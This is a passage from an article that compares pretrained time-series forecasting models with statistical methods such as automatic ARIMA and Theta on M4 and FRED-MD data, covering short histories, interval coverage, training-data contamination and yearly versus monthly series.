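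The sample also isn't typical of M4's monthly data. Its series have a median of 281 training observations, compared with 202 for the full collection, and it excludes the shortest third of the collection. ES-RNN beat FFORMA on the full set of monthly series, with scores of 0.836 and 0.858, but FFORMA is ahead on this sample. Because the choice of series can reverse the order of two entries, the gap of 0.014 between ES-RNN and TimesFM-3 is not a reliable guide to the full collection.

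TimesFM-3's near-tie with statistical methods also held when Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the same series from up to three dates, a year apart. TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 0.914, compared with 0.907 for the classical combination and 0.923 for automatic ARIMA, and neither difference was significant. It significantly beat Theta (0.970) and automatic exponential smoothing (0.951). The M4 entries could not be included because their published forecasts cover only one date.

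With accuracy this close, the choice may depend on speed and licensing. On series of 96 observations, TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor. Automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds on a single core, and Theta took 9 milliseconds. Google's licence for TimesFM-3 allows only non-commercial use, so a company would need a separate agreement, while Chronos-2 has no such restriction.

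### When the history is short

Pretrained models had their clearest advantage in the study when the histories were short. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the forecasts of the official test period using only the last 24, 48 or 96 observations. They kept the MASE denominator from the full history, so the columns are comparable.

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
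| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Classical combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

With two years of data, TiRex's error was 6% lower and TimesFM-3's was 5% lower than that of the classical combination, the best statistical method. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. With four years of data, the combination had caught up, and with full histories, the leading methods were within 2% of one another.

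Artificial series from the same study suggest why. When Ebrahim and colleagues generated seasonal series of 24 observations, automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and automatic exponential smoothing seldom did. Two cycles are too few for the software to estimate a seasonal pattern, even when the cycle length is set to twelve months. A pretrained model can instead draw on the seasonal series in its training data. With at least four cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, the ranking reversed, and automatic ARIMA's errors were 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

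This advantage would hardly affect M4's monthly results, because even the shortest monthly series has 42 training observations. It also has little bearing on M4's yearly series, which are short but have no seasonal pattern to estimate. It matters more for a company with a two-year-old product.

### Interval coverage

TimesFM-3 gives no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so Ebrahim and colleagues compared 80% intervals instead of M4's 95% ones. On the official test period, TimesFM-3's intervals contained 76.1% of outcomes, Chronos-2's 78.3% and TiRex's 80.1%. The figures were 78.9% for the classical combination and 72.3% for Theta.

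TimesFM-3's intervals were therefore too narrow on average, but they still had a better interval score than the combination's (4.54 against 4.76). TimesFM-3 must have placed them better or varied their width more usefully between series. TiRex had the best score, 4.40. The penalty for a miss is 10 times its size for an 80% interval, compared with 40 times in M4, so these scores can't be compared with those from the contest. They also don't measure how well the pretrained models would have estimated the extreme outcomes that M4's intervals had to cover.

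### Training data that include M4

M4's outcomes have been public since July 2018, so a developer can include them in a model's training data, deliberately or not. This is called contamination, and its effect depends on which part of each series the model was trained on. A model trained on the held-out outcomes could reproduce them. Training only on the earlier observations doesn't reveal those outcomes, but the model is then forecasting series it has already seen, much as ES-RNN did after training on the same observations.

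The original Chronos, released in 2024, belongs to the second group. Its developers trained it on M4's monthly series but held out the last 18 observations of each, the official test period. Ebrahim and colleagues warn that the same may apply to its successor, Chronos-Bolt. According to Oreshkin and colleagues, an early version of TimesFM was trained on the full M4 dataset.

TimesFM-3's documented training data exclude M4's monthly series by design, but Google has not documented the synthetic part of the training data. The exclusion also applies to whole datasets, not individual series, so another dataset could contain the same economic series under a different name. Even a model trained without M4 data may benefit from M4, because developers can see how each design scores on public benchmarks that include it.

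Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Marcel Meyer and colleagues examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6%, or roughly 24, were absent from every model's training data. Meyer and colleagues also found that an overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

A comparison in *Reverso* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a smaller effect. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, which includes M4, a version of Chronos-2 trained on some of the benchmark's datasets had an overall MASE of 0.698, and a version trained without them had 0.720. This 3% difference is larger than the gap between TiRex and the classical combination on the M4 sample, so an effect of this size could change how the pretrained models and the combination rank. But contamination doesn't guarantee a good score. Chronos-Bolt had the worst OWA of the pretrained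 models on the M4 sample, even though it may have been trained on M4's monthly data.

### A test on data from 2025 and 2026

To rule out memorised outcomes, Ebrahim and colleagues also used FRED-MD, a monthly database of the American economy. They took 101 series, gave each method the 240 months up to December 2024, and forecast the 18 months to June 2026. The forecast period comes after TimesFM-3's documented training data. TiRex and Chronos-2 came out during that period, so the researchers scored the months from November 2025 separately as well.

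| Method | M4 sample, mean MASE | FRED-MD, mean MASE | FRED-MD, median MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| TiRex | 0.916 | 0.556 | 0.439 |
| Classical combination | 0.929 | 0.556 | 0.445 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.971 | 0.582 | 0.505 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 0.602 | 0.479 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.607 | 0.426 |

Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean error, both over the whole period and from November 2025. TimesFM-3's mean error was 12% higher than ARIMA's, whereas on the M4 sample it had been 1% lower. Much of the 12% gap comes from a few series. For example, TimesFM-3 extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. On the median series its error was close to ARIMA's, and the only method it differed from significantly was the seasonal naive forecast.

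Relative to ARIMA, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 did 12 to 14 percentage points worse on FRED-MD than on M4. Theta and the classical combination, which can't have been trained on M4 beforehand, also lost about four points, so the new data evidently suited ARIMA. Chronos-Bolt, the model most likely to have been trained on M4, lost no more than they did. The larger losses of TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 could be due to contamination, meaning that the models had already seen M4, or to a handful of bad forecasts. The 101 FRED-MD series are too few to tell, because they share one forecast date and come from one country, whose series rise and fall together.

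### Yearly data and the contrast of 2018

In 2018, Legaki and Koutsouri's simple method almost matched ES-RNN on yearly data but was 8% behind on monthly data. The Alexandria study has no yearly series, so it can't show directly whether pretrained models repeat this pattern, but two other papers from 2026 provide some evidence.

Oreshkin and colleagues break down GIFT-Eval results by frequency. The yearly data come entirely from M4, while the monthly data combine M4 with four other datasets. They trained N-BEATS and PatchTST only on series from an ARIMA-based simulator, which rules out contamination. The table gives MASE divided by the MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, which for yearly data repeats the last value.

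| Model | Training data include M4 | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOIRAI-Large | Yes | 0.749 | 0.825 |
| N-BEATS, trained on each dataset | Yes | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| TimesFM, early version | Yes | 0.845 | 0.800 |
| Chronos-Base | At least the monthly series | 0.918 | 0.857 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Fitted to each series | 0.935 | 0.759 |
| N-BEATS, artificial series only | No | 0.944 | 0.746 |
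| PatchTST, artificial series only | No | 0.989 | 0.800 |

On yearly data, the three models known to have been trained on all of M4 perform best, and the two trained only on artificial series barely improve on repeating the last value. On monthly data, N-BEATS did better when trained on artificial series than when trained on each dataset. Training on M4 itself therefore seems to help most on yearly data, perhaps because a network has to learn how long economic growth usually lasts.

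The simulator may, however, partly explain the poor yearly results. It draws the length of the seasonal cycle uniformly from 0 to 52 steps and often mixes in a second cycle, so it rarely produces series without seasonality.

Fu and colleagues trained their model, Reverso, on real data from a collection designed to exclude GIFT-Eval's test datasets. It has 2.6 million parameters, very few for a pretrained forecasting model. Its MASE is 3.25 on M4's yearly data and 0.93 on the monthly data, almost the same as Card, the Oxford team's 2018 entry. THIMA.log, the same team's simple method that halves the past trend, has a yearly MASE of 3.05, 6% lower than Reverso's. On monthly data THIMA.log was less accurate than Card, so Reverso is probably more accurate than THIMA.log there.

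The contrast of 2018 seems to persist, at least in direction. Pretrained models clearly beat Legaki and Koutsouri's method on long monthly series, while on yearly data a simple damped trend remains ahead of Reverso, the only pretrained model that can be compared directly. But Reverso may not represent larger models, because Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it lags behind them on short series. It needs an input of 2,048 values and pads shorter series by repeating the earliest observation, so a typical yearly series supplies less than 2% of its input. A better test would be to run TimesFM-3 and TiRex on M4's yearly series and compare the results with Legaki and Koutsouri's published forecasts.
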